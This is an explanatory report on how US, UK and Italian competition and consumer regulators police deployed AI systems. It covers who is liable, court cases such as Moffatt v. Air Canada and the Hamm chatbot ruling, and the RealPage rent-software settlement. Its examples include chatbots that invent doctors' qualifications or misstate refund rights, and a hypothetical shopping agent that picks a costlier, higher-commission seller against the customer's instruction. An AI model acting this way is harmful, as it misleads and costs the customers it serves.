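# How regulators monitor and enforce limits on the behaviour of deployed AI systems

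## The regulators, their powers and the systems they oversee

Competition and consumer authorities are public bodies that police how firms treat their rivals and customers. Firms now use artificial intelligence (AI) to set prices, write advertisements, answer complaints and pay refunds, so these authorities have begun to police what the AI does. They rely mainly on general laws, several of which predate computers, and they usually encounter a system only after people have started using it.

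A deployed AI system is one that a firm already uses in its business or offers to others, rather than one still in development or testing. Often one firm, the provider, builds or supplies the system, and another, the deployer, uses it in dealings with customers or rivals. When a furniture shop rents a customer-service chatbot from a software company, the shop is the deployer and the software company is the provider. A company that builds a chatbot and offers it directly to the public is both.

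An AI agent is an AI system that is given a goal and then plans and takes actions, such as making a payment or issuing a refund, with little human direction. In *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) contrasted agents with today's chatbots, which mainly generate responses and leave the user to act on them. In March 2026 the CMA found that businesses were already using agents to handle service requests and process refunds, though mostly within narrow limits and often with a member of staff ready to take over. Meta launched Muse, a personal agent for consumers, in the UK on 24 November, and the CMA (2026) expects similar products there in the coming months.

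### What competition law and consumer law forbid

Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, protects rivalry between firms. It bars competitors from agreeing to limit that rivalry, for instance by fixing prices, and bars a firm with great market power from unfairly shutting others out. It also controls mergers, which matter little here.

A landlord may lawfully let a program set its rents, but may not use the program to coordinate with competitors. Suppose the owners of most large apartment blocks in a city use the same program. Each owner enters the rents its tenants actually pay, which are nonpublic data (commercially sensitive information that rivals could not find out for themselves). The program pools these figures and recommends a rent for every vacant flat. The owners have not spoken to each other, but each is setting rents with the help of its rivals' private data, and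 each may know that the others are doing the same. Competition lawyers call this arrangement "hub and spoke" because the owners coordinate through the software firm, which is the hub. The best-known case of this kind is the American one against the rent-software firm RealPage.

Consumer law bars traders from misleading buyers, putting undue pressure on them or binding them to unfair terms. The legal tests concern the effect on an ordinary buyer, and a regulator does not have to prove that the firm meant to deceive. According to *Unfair commercial practices affecting consumers and microenterprises*, published by Italy's competition authority (AGCM), a practice is unfair if the trader takes less care than a professional should and the practice distorts, or probably would distort, an ordinary consumer's buying decisions. Under American law, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is material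 and likely to mislead a consumer who is acting reasonably.

A chatbot can fail such tests without anyone at the firm noticing. For example, a customer might ask to return a pair of headphones nine days after receiving them from an online shop. UK law gives online buyers 14 days to change their minds about most goods, but the chatbot replies that the shop refunds only faulty items, and the customer gives up. The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) gives similar examples of an agent that overlooks a shop's extended returns policy when deciding on refunds and another that keeps giving people wrong information about their cancellation rights. The error costs one buyer perhaps £40, but the total loss is much larger if the chatbot repeats it in every conversation. The CMA presses firms to act especially fast where an agent deals with large numbers of people or with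 vulnerable customers.

### The American agencies

The Antitrust Division of the US Department of Justice enforces the Sherman Act of 1890 and the Clayton Act of 1914. Under the Sherman Act, according to the department's *The Antitrust Laws*, agreements among competitors to fix prices or wages, rig bids or divide up customers are crimes. Other agreements that reduce competition, such as some exclusive contracts, lead to civil suits. The department prosecutes agreements criminally mainly in the plainest cases among competitors, according to *Prior Approvals*, part of its manual for prosecutors. In May 2026 it confirmed that certain algorithmic pricing conduct could lead to criminal charges, according to *AI* (2026), an overview by the law firm Stephenson Harwood. The department must go to court in both criminal and civil cases because it cannot fine a company on its own authority.

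The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) covers both fields. Section 5 of the FTC Act, also from 1914, outlaws "unfair methods of competition" and "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". An act is unfair to consumers if it causes or is likely to cause them substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. According to the FTC's memo on its own powers (2025), the procedure begins with a complaint. A firm may settle by accepting a consent order, which makes the settlement terms binding. The FTC opens the proposed terms to public comment, normally for thirty days. A firm that contests the complaint goes before an administrative law judge inside the agency, then the commissioners, and can finally appeal to a federal court.

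At the end of that process stands an order to stop, with no fine attached. The FTC can seek a civil penalty under the Act in three situations, and in all of them the firm had some form of notice:

- the firm has violated a final order that already binds it;
- it has broken one of the FTC's trade regulation rules, and knew or should have known that the rule forbade the conduct;
- it has copied a practice that the FTC condemned in a litigated case against someone else, with actual knowledge that the practice was unlawful.

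Even then, a federal district court imposes the penalty. A shop whose chatbot misstates refund rights for the first time would therefore face an order about its future conduct, unless a more specific statute or rule covers what it did. The FTC can also ask a court for an injunction or, in some circumstances, for money to repay consumers.

State attorneys general are their states' chief legal officers. The Clayton Act lets them sue in federal court on behalf of their residents, for an injunction or for three times the residents' losses. Most states also have their own antitrust laws, which closely follow the federal ones. The FTC Act gives attorneys general no enforcement role, so they rely on state statutes in consumer cases. They too must win in court or negotiate a settlement.

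### The British and Italian authorities

The CMA enforces the Competition Act 1998, which prohibits restrictive agreements and the abuse of a dominant position, and it can itself fine firms for breaches. According to Stephenson Harwood's overview, in March 2026 it opened an investigation under the Act into hotel chains' use of a shared data analytics platform, an arrangement that clearly resembles the shared rent program.

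In consumer protection, the CMA long had to ask a court to rule that a firm had broken the law. Since 6 April 2025, when the consumer regime of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 came into force, it has been able to fine firms directly for consumer breaches, as the law firm Slaughter and May points out. According to the CMA's summary of how it uses its new powers (CMA, 2025), it can demand information from any business at any time, even without an open case. It may open an investigation if it has reasonable grounds for suspicion, and it typically names the business in public. If the evidence supports a breach, it issues a provisional infringement notice setting out the alleged breach and any proposed penalty. The firm can reply in writing, at a hearing or both. The ticket site viagogo reached this stage on 19 November 2026, when the CMA (2026) provisionally found that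 the site had failed to show buyers the total price upfront.

If the firm's answer does not persuade the CMA, the CMA issues a final infringement notice. The penalty can reach 10% of the firm's global turnover or £300,000, whichever is greater. The maximum is therefore £300,000 for a retailer with worldwide sales of £2 million, and £2 billion for a retailer with sales of £20 billion. The notice will usually also direct the firm to stop the infringement, and may direct it to compensate customers or change its procedures. A firm that ignores a direction without a reasonable excuse can be fined up to a further 5% of global turnover or £150,000, whichever is greater, and can face daily penalties as well. The firm has 60 days to appeal to the courts.

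A firm can leave this track early by settling or by offering undertakings. A firm that settles admits the breach, gives up its right to appeal and gets up to 40% off the penalty. Undertakings, the British name for commitments, are promises that a firm offers and a regulator makes binding. They usually close the case without a finding of infringement. If the CMA accepts a firm's undertakings, the firm pays no penalty and admits nothing.

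The CMA has used these powers often, but hardly at all on AI. Cochrane's (2026) review of the first eighteen months, *Direct consumer enforcement*, counted 20 investigations. Since April 2026 the CMA had settled seven cases, imposed more than £11.8 million in fines and ordered more than £2.3 million in redress. Most of the conduct she describes is common in online retail, such as hidden fees, misleading discounts and fake reviews. The only AI product among the investigations is Microsoft's Copilot. The CMA is examining what Microsoft told subscribers when it added AI features to their Microsoft 365 plans, not whether the assistant answers questions correctly.

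Italy's Autorità Garante della Concorrenza e del Mercato (AGCM) also enforces both competition and consumer law and decides cases itself. It applies Law 287 of 1990 to anti-competitive agreements in Italy, and Article 101 of the EU treaty where an agreement affects trade between member states. In consumer cases, it applies the Italian Consumer Code. According to the AGCM's *Consumer protection*, it can order interim measures during a case and fine firms up to €10 million. Unlike the British maximum, this limit does not rise with the size of the firm.

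The AGCM has used these consumer powers on AI products more often than the CMA. In April 2026 it closed cases against DeepSeek, Mistral and the chatbot service NOVA AI after the companies committed to warn users about "hallucinations", the false statements that such systems sometimes generate. In November it opened a case on Use AI, which sells access to several companies' models through one subscription. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Antitrust* reported that the AGCM suspects the firm of telling customers too little about hallucinations and about how a trial turns into a paid plan, and of hindering their fourteen-day right to withdraw. The firm has 30 days to hand over documents, and the case should end within 270 days.

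| Regulator | Competition law | Consumer law | Who imposes a fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Department of Justice | Sherman Act, Clayton Act | Takes criminal referrals from the FTC | A court |
| FTC | FTC Act (Section 5), Clayton Act | FTC Act (Section 5) | A court, as a rule only after an earlier order or rule |
| US state attorneys general | Clayton Act, state antitrust laws | State consumer laws | A court |
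| CMA (UK) | Competition Act 1998 | Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 | The CMA, subject to appeal |
| AGCM (Italy) | Law 287/1990, Article 101 of the EU treaty | Consumer Code | The AGCM, subject to appeal |

### Why oversight comes after deployment

These laws govern conduct, whatever technology a firm uses, and except for large mergers they seldom require anyone to ask permission first. A company can put a chatbot on its website without telling the FTC. A practical reason for this is that whether a system breaks the law often depends on how a firm uses it and what it tells people. The same pricing program may be harmless when it uses public listings and unlawful when it uses rivals' confidential rents, and an inspector who examined the code before launch would see no difference. The FTC took a similar position in a policy statement it proposed in July 2026. *A Look at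 the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) reports that the agency does not regard an incorrect output as necessarily a breach in itself, but that it comes under Section 5 if, for example, the company misrepresented how likely errors were. The drawback of waiting for conduct is that some customers may lose money before a regulator acts.

Under product-safety law, by contrast, the maker must show that a lift or a medical device meets the requirements before selling it. The EU's AI Act extends that approach to "high-risk" AI, such as software that sorts job applications. Legislators amended the Act in 2026 and postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for listed uses and August 2028 for AI inside products that already have safety rules, according to the latest update of the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). Most of the Act's other provisions have applied since August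 2026. The Act also bans nine practices. Eight of the bans, including those on social scoring and harmful manipulation, took effect in February 2025. The ninth, on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, applies from 2 December 2026.

Competition and consumer regulators sometimes intervene before a product launches or contract terms take effect. An Italian firm may ask the AGCM to review new contract terms before using them, and the authority normally answers within 120 days, according to the AGCM's *Unfair contract terms*. In Britain, Meta told the CMA about Muse several weeks before the launch. The CMA raised concerns about the terms and conditions, and Meta made them fairer to consumers. The CMA did not approve the product and can still act against it.

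### The cycle of oversight

Oversight of a deployed system runs in a cycle because no licence marks the end of the work. The regulator needs a limit, which is any rule it can judge the system's behaviour against, from a general legal prohibition to a clause in a settlement. It must then observe the system in use and decide whether its behaviour has broken the limit. It responds with anything from advice to prosecution, then checks whether the firm does what it promised or what the order requires. The FTC monitors compliance with all its orders, and the CMA can demand documents that prove compliance. If the firm fails the check, the cycle can start again, often with a stricter limit.

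The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) is reviewing how Meta's AI agent, Muse, is presented and how it functions. Muse must comply with ordinary UK consumer law, and the CMA's March guidance explained how that law applies to AI agents. Together with the data protection, financial and communications regulators, the CMA has also set up an online form where users can report problems with Muse or any other agent. It has not announced any finding of a breach, and its only response so far has been to hold talks with Meta, which are continuing.

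## Who answers for what an AI system does

When a chatbot misleads customers, the regulator has to decide which firm is responsible, because it cannot fine the chatbot itself. This is usually the firm that offers the chatbot to customers. In its March 2026 guidance, the CMA told British businesses that they are responsible for an AI agent "in the same way you are responsible for what an employee does", even if another company designed or supplies it. A shop that rents an AI agent to handle refunds therefore cannot send customers who complain about it to the software company.

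### What the CMA expects of a firm

The guidance explains existing law and creates no new offences. In it the CMA asks firms to do four things:

- tell customers that they are dealing with AI if knowing this might affect their decisions, and avoid exaggerating what the AI does;
- train the agent to respect customers' legal and contractual rights, to avoid misleading them by what it says or leaves out, and to obtain any consent the law requires, then test it before launch;
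- monitor the agent regularly, with a person checking that its decisions are correct;
- refine it quickly, for example by rewriting its prompts, if its results break the law or might do so.

A firm that buys its agent from a supplier must check that the supplier has trained the agent properly. The CMA warns that firms may break the law if they neglect training or react slowly to problems. A firm that follows all of this advice can still break the law, because the CMA holds the firm responsible whenever its agent does something illegal.

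In one of the CMA's examples, an AI refund agent has to apply both the customer's legal rights and the shop's own returns policy. Someone with suitable experience should regularly read the agent's exchanges with customers to check that it identified the kind of refund each person wanted and applied the right deadline and amount.

Another example is a comparison service whose agent asks customers what they want and recommends the cheapest matching deals. The results must be accurate and fit the customer's criteria. The firm should also disclose how much of the market the agent searched, how it ranks the results and what links the firm has with suppliers.

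### The argument behind the rule

The CMA's position rests on a short argument:

1. A firm answers for conduct carried out on its behalf.
2. An AI system that a firm uses to deal with customers acts on the firm's behalf.
3. Therefore the firm answers for what the system does.

Companies have challenged both premises in court. Air Canada disputed the principle that a firm answers for those who act for it. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that Moffatt could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. It linked to a page stating that passengers could not apply after travel, and the airline refused to pay. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, awarded Moffatt C$650.88, the difference between the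 fares paid and the bereavement fares.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from any of its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. It gave no reason for this position, which would also mean that an airline did not answer for its call-centre staff. The tribunal said the argument amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity, and the case became known for that idea. It held that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything there. The ruling carries little weight as precedent, and it is not much of a test of generative AI because Air Canada never explained how its chatbot worked.

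A German case from 2026 tested whether an AI system acts on a firm's behalf. Aesthetify sells beauty treatments and has two doctors as managing directors, known to the public as Dr Rick and Dr Nick. Its chatbot told a user that they were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, then credited them with two further specialist titles that do not exist. Neither man had completed any specialist training. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW sued, and on 12 May the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ordered the company not to repeat the claims. The association has published the judgment.

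Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, by calculating probabilities, and that no human had decided on the answers. It also said that an outside firm had built the chatbot and trained it only on Aesthetify's own web pages, which contained no false claims about the two men. The court replied that Aesthetify had chosen to use the chatbot and could decide how it dealt with customers. The company had shown this after the association complained, when it had the chatbot reworked to answer questions about specialist status neutrally and added a filter that blocked the German word for "specialist". The judges compared the chatbot to a program that assembles contracts from a customer's answers. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had ruled in 2021 that such a program's output was the conduct of the company behind it.

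### Software is not an employee

The CMA's comparison of AI agents to employees looks weak if firms answer for their staff because they can direct and punish them. An employee understands instructions, can ask about unclear ones and knows that ignoring them may lead to dismissal. An AI agent may misread an instruction without any sign of doubt, and the firm cannot discipline it.

The Hamm court avoided this problem by treating the chatbot as a technical tool. According to Härting's *A chatbot gone astray*, a law firm's account of the case, the court relied on the company's responsibility for the tool and its sufficient influence over it. In some ways a firm has more control over software than over staff. Aesthetify's filter applied to every later conversation, whereas a manager who sends a memo to fifty sales assistants cannot be sure they will all read it. A firm can also switch off an agent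 it cannot steer.

The comparison with employees does not hold for promises. Liang's *Hangzhou AI hallucination case* describes a Chinese dispute in which an AI app gave a user a wrong address for a university campus, insisted that the address was right and promised to pay 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. The user sued the company that developed and ran the app. In January 2026 the Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed the claim, holding that an AI is not a legal subject and cannot act as a company's representative. According to Sixth Tone, the court added that the developer had not authorised the system to express intent on its behalf.

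That reasoning would probably help a shop less if it had authorised its agent to make such decisions. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), which joins the CMA with three other UK regulators, describes such an agent in *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026). The paper's imaginary retailer lets an assistant issue vouchers and apply discounts up to preset limits. If the limit is £20 and the assistant offers a customer a £10 voucher, the retailer can hardly say it never authorised the offer. A £10,000 voucher would exceed the limit, so it would be closer to the Chinese case.

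### The provider changes the system

Firms that sell AI agents largely get the underlying models from other companies, according to *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025). If one of those companies updates its model, a shop that tested an agent in March may be using a noticeably different one in April. It seems harsh to hold the shop responsible for an update it did not make and may not have known about.

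The case for holding the shop responsible is that it chose the supplier and deals with the customers, who have no contract with the model's developer and may never learn its name. The shop can also take precautions. Cooley's *AI Agents and Consumer Law*, a law firm's commentary on the CMA guidance, advises firms to retest an agent whenever its implementation changes, keep reviewing it and seek protections in their contracts with providers. The Hamm court likewise rejected Aesthetify's plea that it could not have foreseen the false statements. The judges reasoned that patients were bound to ask about the doctors' qualifications and that a careful firm would have realised the chatbot might invent an answer.

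The objection still has some force for small businesses, which cannot inspect a large provider's model and may have to accept its standard terms. But this is a reason to give providers duties as well, not to release the shop from its own. The CMA guidance tells deployers that they remain responsible when someone else built the agent, but it does not say that the builder is free of responsibility. Cooley goes further, reading the guidance as placing legal responsibility on the deployer and not on the company that designed or trained the model.

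Providers have had to answer for some uses of their systems. Jiang (May 2026) reported in *AI firms penalized for fake product review scheme* that a court in Hangzhou had ordered two AI service providers to pay a social media platform 100,000 yuan (about $14,700) for using AI to mass-produce fake product endorsements.

### Several firms share control

In the DRCF's retail example, the assistant also deals with payment processors, insurers and couriers. Suppose a customer returns a coat, the courier's agent wrongly records that the parcel never arrived, and the shop's agent relies on that record to refuse a refund. The courier could have kept a better record, the shop could have asked for proof of postage, and the provider could have designed the agent to query a missing parcel before refusing a refund. Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI* calls this the "many hands problem".

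More than one firm can be responsible, but the customer does not need to work out how they share the blame. The shop refused her refund, so it answers to her, and it can try to recover the money from the courier. California enacted a similar law, AB 316, in 2025. According to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can no longer defend a civil claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It can still offer evidence about causation, foreseeability and comparative fault, meaning how much of the blame belongs to others.

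This reply works best when one firm clearly dealt with the customer. The DRCF expects that responsibility may become harder to establish as agents deal with one another and errors spread from one to the next. It suggests that firms log which agent took each action. In *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences*, a workshop report from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), participants made a more ambitious proposal. They wanted rules that assign each stage, from configuring the model to deploying the agent, to a particular party in advance, so that each party could put safeguards in place and price its risk.

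### Conduct, fault and the power to fix

Disputes about AI often confuse three questions: whose conduct it was, whether liability requires fault, and who can correct the system. In the Hamm judgment, the court treated the chatbot's false answers as Aesthetify's own conduct. The association obtained its order without having to show that anyone at the company had been careless or dishonest. Aesthetify had corrected the chatbot within two weeks of the complaint, but the case continued because the company refused to sign a binding promise, backed by a penalty, not to repeat the claims. If the company breaks the order, it faces a fine of up to €250,000, but only for a breach that was its fault.

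Cooley points out that British consumer law bans some practices outright and treats others as misleading if they lead a consumer to make a different "transactional decision", such as whether to buy something or ask for a refund. A chatbot's invented answer can meet that test even if nobody intended it to mislead. How careful the firm was can still matter in law, as the Italian test of professional care shows.

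Private claims for compensation more often depend on fault. Moffatt had to prove negligence, and won because the tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. The user in the Chinese campus case lost. Liang explains that China's courts treat generative AI as a service rather than a product, so a provider is not liable for a wrong answer unless it was at fault. DLA Piper suggests that courts may in effect be holding companies strictly liable for their chatbots' output, which describes the Hamm ruling better than the Canadian one. Competition law has a further difficulty with intent, since pricing programs might keep prices high without any agreement between people.

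The Hamm judges rejected an argument firms sometimes make, that everyone knows chatbots make mistakes. They said that many people trust a machine more than a person, and that Aesthetify would hardly have installed a chatbot if it expected patients to doubt the answers. Sixteen days later a regional court in Munich took a similar view of AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that Google shows with its search results. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) reports that a summary had wrongly accused a publishing house of running subscription scams. The court treated the text as Google's own because Google's system had composed it and made claims found in none of the linked pages. Users' ability to check those pages did not excuse Google, particularly as the summary carried no visible warning.

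A prominent warning might have helped Google, since Chinese courts have given weight to clear warnings. A warning would probably help a shop less if its agent misstated its refund policy, because customers have few better places to ask. Germany's highest civil court may settle part of this, as the Hamm court allowed an appeal. The Hamm judges also left open whether a firm answers for a false statement that a user provoked with a loaded question.

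### A refund agent after an update

Suppose an online shop rents an AI agent that handles 200 valid refund requests a day and made almost no errors in tests before launch. The provider then updates the model overnight, and the agent starts counting the 14-day cancellation period from the date of the order instead of the date of delivery. It now wrongly refuses 20 customers a day. If the average refund is £40, customers lose £800 a day. If the shop reviews the agent's decisions once a fortnight, the error could run for 14 days and 280 customers would lose £11,200. If the shop checks refusals daily, it might find the problem after 20 customers have lost £800.

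Under the CMA's approach, the refusals are the shop's conduct despite the provider's update. The shop can be in breach without having known about the error, although a regulator may well treat a shop that reacted on the first day more leniently than one that ignored two weeks of complaints. Only the provider can restore the old model, but the shop can send every refusal to a member of staff that same morning, or have an ordinary program calculate the deadline. It must also find and repay the customers the agent has already refused. Cooley warns that fixing the agent is no defence to past breaches.

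Whether the shop can recover its losses from the provider depends mainly on their contract. Its claim is strong if the provider promised 30 days' notice of updates and gave none, and weaker if the provider sent a notice that nobody at the shop read.

If the provider supplies the same agent to 500 shops of similar size, the error would affect 10,000 customers a day. A regulator could pursue each shop, since each answers for its own refusals, but the provider could correct the fault everywhere at once. It would make sense to contact the provider first, even if the shops remain legally responsible.

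### A shopping agent paid by sellers

A customer asks a shopping agent to buy the cheapest washing machine that meets her requirements. Shop A sells a suitable model for £380 and pays the agent's provider a commission of 8%. Shop B sells the same model for £350 and pays 2%. The provider earns £30.40 if the agent buys from A and £7 if it buys from B. The agent buys from A, so the customer pays £30 more than she needed to and the provider earns £23.40 extra.

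The agent acts for the consumer when it places the order, but the provider is still a trader in its dealings with her, because it offered her a service that included choosing the machine. In the CMA's comparison example, which applies closely, the results should match the customer's criteria and the firm should disclose its links with suppliers. Disclosing the commission would not be enough, because she asked for the cheapest machine and did not get it.

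The provider would answer for this result even if nobody there intended it. Engineers might have trained the agent to increase revenue without noticing that it had learned to favour shops with high commissions. The provider is also the firm best placed to fix the problem, by removing commission from the ranking. Shop A has done nothing wrong merely by paying a commission and selling at its advertised price, but it would answer for its own conduct if it designed its website to mislead visiting agents. The DRCF mentions that websites might appeal to an agent's goals to promote particular offers.

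Malloch and Rust (2026), in *Custobots and consumer law*, ask whether tests built around an "average consumer" and a "transactional decision" will still work when software makes the choice. A customer whose agent chose between two shops never saw their prices, so it is hard to say that either shop's page influenced her. But she decided to use the agent and let it spend her money. If the provider misled her into believing that the agent would look for the lowest price, the existing test can cover that decision. The test fits less easily if a shop's website misleads the agent, because no person has read the false statement.

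## What a limit is and how one is written for an AI system

Once a regulator knows which firm is responsible for an AI system, it needs a rule for judging the system's behaviour. This rule, or limit, can be broad, such as "traders must not mislead consumers", or narrow, such as "this program must not learn from leases that are still running". The broad rule covers conduct that legislators did not foresee, but it leaves the regulator and the firm to argue over whether a particular answer was misleading. The narrow rule leaves less to argue about, but a firm may be able to redesign its product so that the rule no longer applies.

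### From general law to court orders

Limits differ in precision (how much they specify about what an engineer should build) and in force (how readily a breach leads to a penalty).

A general prohibition binds every firm but gives engineers little help. The ban on misleading consumers does not specify how a chatbot should describe a returns policy, and the regulator must prove in each case that the conduct was likely to affect buyers. Guidance is more precise. The CMA's guidance on AI agents, for instance, describes what a refund agent should check, but creates no new offences.

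Commitments and consent orders bind only the firms that agreed to them, so they can name particular products, databases and deadlines. If a firm breaks one, the regulator does not have to argue the general law again. The AGCM can fine a company for breaking a commitment, and an American court can hold a company in contempt for breaking a consent judgment. Consent orders therefore tend to be the most precise, followed by commitments, guidance and general prohibitions. They rank in much the same order by legal force, except that guidance has the least.

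The two qualities also depend on each other. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), which explains its settlement with the rent-software firm RealPage, notes that a court may hold the company in contempt for breaking any provision stated "specifically and in reasonable detail". A vaguely worded order would therefore be much harder to enforce.

### What a limit can bind

A limit can apply to the data that goes into a system, its design, its outputs, what the firm tells users, or the firm's own procedures. Some of these are much easier to check than others.

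| What the limit binds | Example | Easier to check | Harder to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data going in | No confidential rents from rivals | Which databases feed the program, given access to the code | Whether forbidden data shaped a model months ago |
| Design features | Users can reject a recommended price | Whether the setting exists | Whether awkward screens or sales staff discourage people from using it |
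| Outputs | No refusal of a valid refund | A sample of decisions, where the right answer is known | Outputs with no agreed right answer, such as a fair rent |
| Disclosures to users | A warning that a chatbot may give false answers | Whether the warning is on the screen | Whether people notice it and act on it |
| The firm's procedures | Annual training, tests before launch | Records of the training and tests | Whether the procedure improved the system's behaviour |

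A refund agent might wrongly count the 14-day cancellation period from the date of the order instead of the date of delivery. A regulator could require the shop to give the agent every delivery date, have staff review each refusal, or tell customers how to challenge a decision. It could also require a daily check of a sample of decisions, or forbid the shop to refuse any valid request made within 14 days of delivery. The ban prohibits the harm itself, whatever caused the error, but it works only because everyone can agree on the right answer. Nobody can calculate the right rent for a flat in the same way, so limits on rent-setting software mostly restrict the data it uses and how it is designed.

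### The RealPage settlement

RealPage is the largest American supplier of commercial software that recommends apartment rents. Its programs drew on competing landlords' private records, including signed leases, renewal offers and occupancy forecasts. The Justice Department and a group of states sued the company in August 2024, and the department reached a settlement in November 2025.

The terms of RealPage's settlement are in the Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025). The department received eight public comments and still supported that text, according to its *Response to Public Comments* (2026). Dixon's *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (2026) reports that a federal judge in North Carolina approved the settlement in May. According to the broadcaster WSOC-TV's account of the approved judgment, RealPage has agreed to stop using other owners' nonpublic data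 to calculate rents, which matches the central clause of the proposed text. The company did not have to admit any wrongdoing.

The judgment lasts seven years, although the department can end it after four. It settles only the federal claims. According to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*, RealPage has argued that the settlement leaves the states with nothing to sue over, and the states have asked the court to reject that argument.

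Most of the data clauses depend on a distinction between training and running the software. In training, RealPage analyses past records to build a model, for example one that predicts whether a tenant will renew. When a landlord runs the software, it applies the model to a particular building and recommends a rent. Rivals' data can influence the rent at either stage, so the judgment has separate rules for each.

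### Rivals' data when the software runs

The judgment requires RealPage to stop using "Unaffiliated Property Data" when its software runs. Suppose landlord A is pricing a two-bedroom flat. Landlord B, across the street, advertises a similar flat at $2,000 but privately accepted $1,850 last week. The software may use A's own records and B's advertised $2,000, which any renter can see, but not the $1,850.

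The clause is meant to restore competitors' uncertainty about each other. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) on the landlord Willow Bridge argues that landlords without access to each other's nonpublic data are more likely to act independently and compete harder. If landlord A does not know how many of landlord B's flats are empty or what B actually charges, A may cut its rent to be safe. A rent recommendation that reflects B's private figures removes that pressure to cut, even if A never sees the figures.

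There is an exception for new buildings, which have little history of their own. RealPage may use records from another owner's building if the landlord has no comparable building elsewhere. Those records must come from a different metropolitan area, and RealPage must stop using them once the new building has two years of its own records. It cannot give the same records to competing owners in one area, because they would then be pricing from identical data. RealPage may also keep making limited use of landlord surveys it carried out before 30 September 2024.

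A less obvious exception comes from the definition of "Unaffiliated Property Data", which does not include information about a rival that a landlord types into the software. If A learns of B's $1,850 and enters it, the clause does not stop the software from using it to price A's flats. The American Antitrust Institute (2026), a non-profit group that favours strong antitrust enforcement, warned that this exception could make the rule meaningless in a city with only a few big landlords. The landlords might break antitrust law by swapping such figures, but the Justice Department would have to find that out city by city. The institute appears to be mistaken in writing that RealPage could also train its models on typed-in data, because the training clause forbids it. Another clause stops RealPage from passing the data to other owners.

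The American Antitrust Institute found a more basic ambiguity in the same paragraph. The judgment defines a "Subject Property" as one for which the software recommends rents, and an unaffiliated property as one with a different owner from "a Subject Property". If the subject property is the single building being priced, the ban covers every other owner's building. But if the term means all the buildings that use the software, the ban might cover only landlords who do not use it, and RealPage could keep pooling its customers' data.

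The institute thought other parts of the text supported the stricter reading. The department's explanation that recommendations must rest on an owner's own nonpublic data or on public information also supports that reading. The judgment also requires the court to interpret it in a way that gives full effect to the purposes of antitrust law. RealPage would probably lose if it argued for the looser reading, but a clearer definition would have prevented the argument. The institute pointed to the government's 2010 settlement with Ticketmaster. The Justice Department considered its terms clear but still had to ask a court to clarify them ten years later.

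### Training on old leases

RealPage may train its models on other owners' nonpublic data only if the data is at least 12 months old and does not come from an active lease. This restriction is meant to keep the models' predictions from revealing current market conditions to competing landlords.

The ban on data from active leases excludes rents that are old enough to meet the age requirement but that tenants are still paying. If a tenant signed an 18-month lease in January 2025, the agreed rent was 12 months old in January 2026, but the tenant would go on paying it until that summer. Few leases raise this problem, since 12 months is the most common length and only about 7% of American leases are longer, according to figures the Justice Department cites.

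Under the judgment, the leases in a copy of RealPage's database no longer count as active if the copy is at least 16 months old when a model trained on it goes into use. This lets an inspector check the date of one file instead of the end dates of thousands of leases. The rule is slightly inaccurate, because a two-year lease signed shortly before RealPage made the copy could still be active when the model goes into use.

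Rents get extra protection. RealPage may use other owners' rents to train only one model, which predicts whether a tenant will renew after the landlord has approved a renewal offer. The model needs this data because a renewal offer sets a rent. RealPage cannot use the data to calculate a "market rent" or to rank a building against its competitors.

### No local models of rivals' data

Even old records could help landlords coordinate if a model learned from them how renters behave in one city, because every landlord there would benefit from the others' experience. The judgment therefore bars RealPage from using models trained on other owners' nonpublic data if those models can identify geographic effects narrower than the whole country. Three existing models, which predict applications and renewals, are exempt and may distinguish between states.

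The Justice Department accepted state-level effects because states tend to be larger than the largest local rental markets in its complaint. That reasoning is stronger for a large state such as Texas than for some smaller places. For example, the judgment counts the District of Columbia as a state, but the District is only part of the Washington metropolitan area, so a "statewide" effect there could be narrower than the local market.

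The clause also allows local models that use only public information, such as advertised rents. The American Antitrust Institute asked how the settlement would prevent RealPage from developing collusive pricing rules if it could add detailed, up-to-date local data from public sources. Such a model would have less data on the discounts landlords actually give, but the difference might be small in a city where most landlords advertise their real rents.

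### Features that pushed rents upwards

The government alleged that some of the software's features favoured higher rents whatever data it used. One of these features limits how much a recommended rent can change from one day to the next. If the software allowed rises of up to 5% a day but falls of only 1%, reversing a single 5% rise would take at least five days. The judgment requires the limits on rises and falls to be the same percentage, which the landlord chooses. With a limit of 3%, a rent of $2,000 could move to anywhere between $1,940 and $2,060 the next day.

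A related clause deals with what the government called a "hard floor" and a "soft ceiling". The software calculated a range of rents from competitors' figures and, according to the complaint, would recommend rents above the range but not below it. RealPage must now offer landlords optional settings that allow recommendations to go as far below the range as above it. For a range of $1,800 to $2,200 and a margin of 5% on each side, the software could recommend anything from $1,710 to $2,310.

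Two more clauses concern empty flats. If a landlord needs to let ten flats this month and the software lowers the target to eight, it can recommend higher rents because fewer flats need tenants. The judgment bars RealPage from lowering the target, except to round it to a whole number. Another feature raises the recommended rent once enough flats of one type have tenants, and RealPage must now base that increase only on the building's own information.

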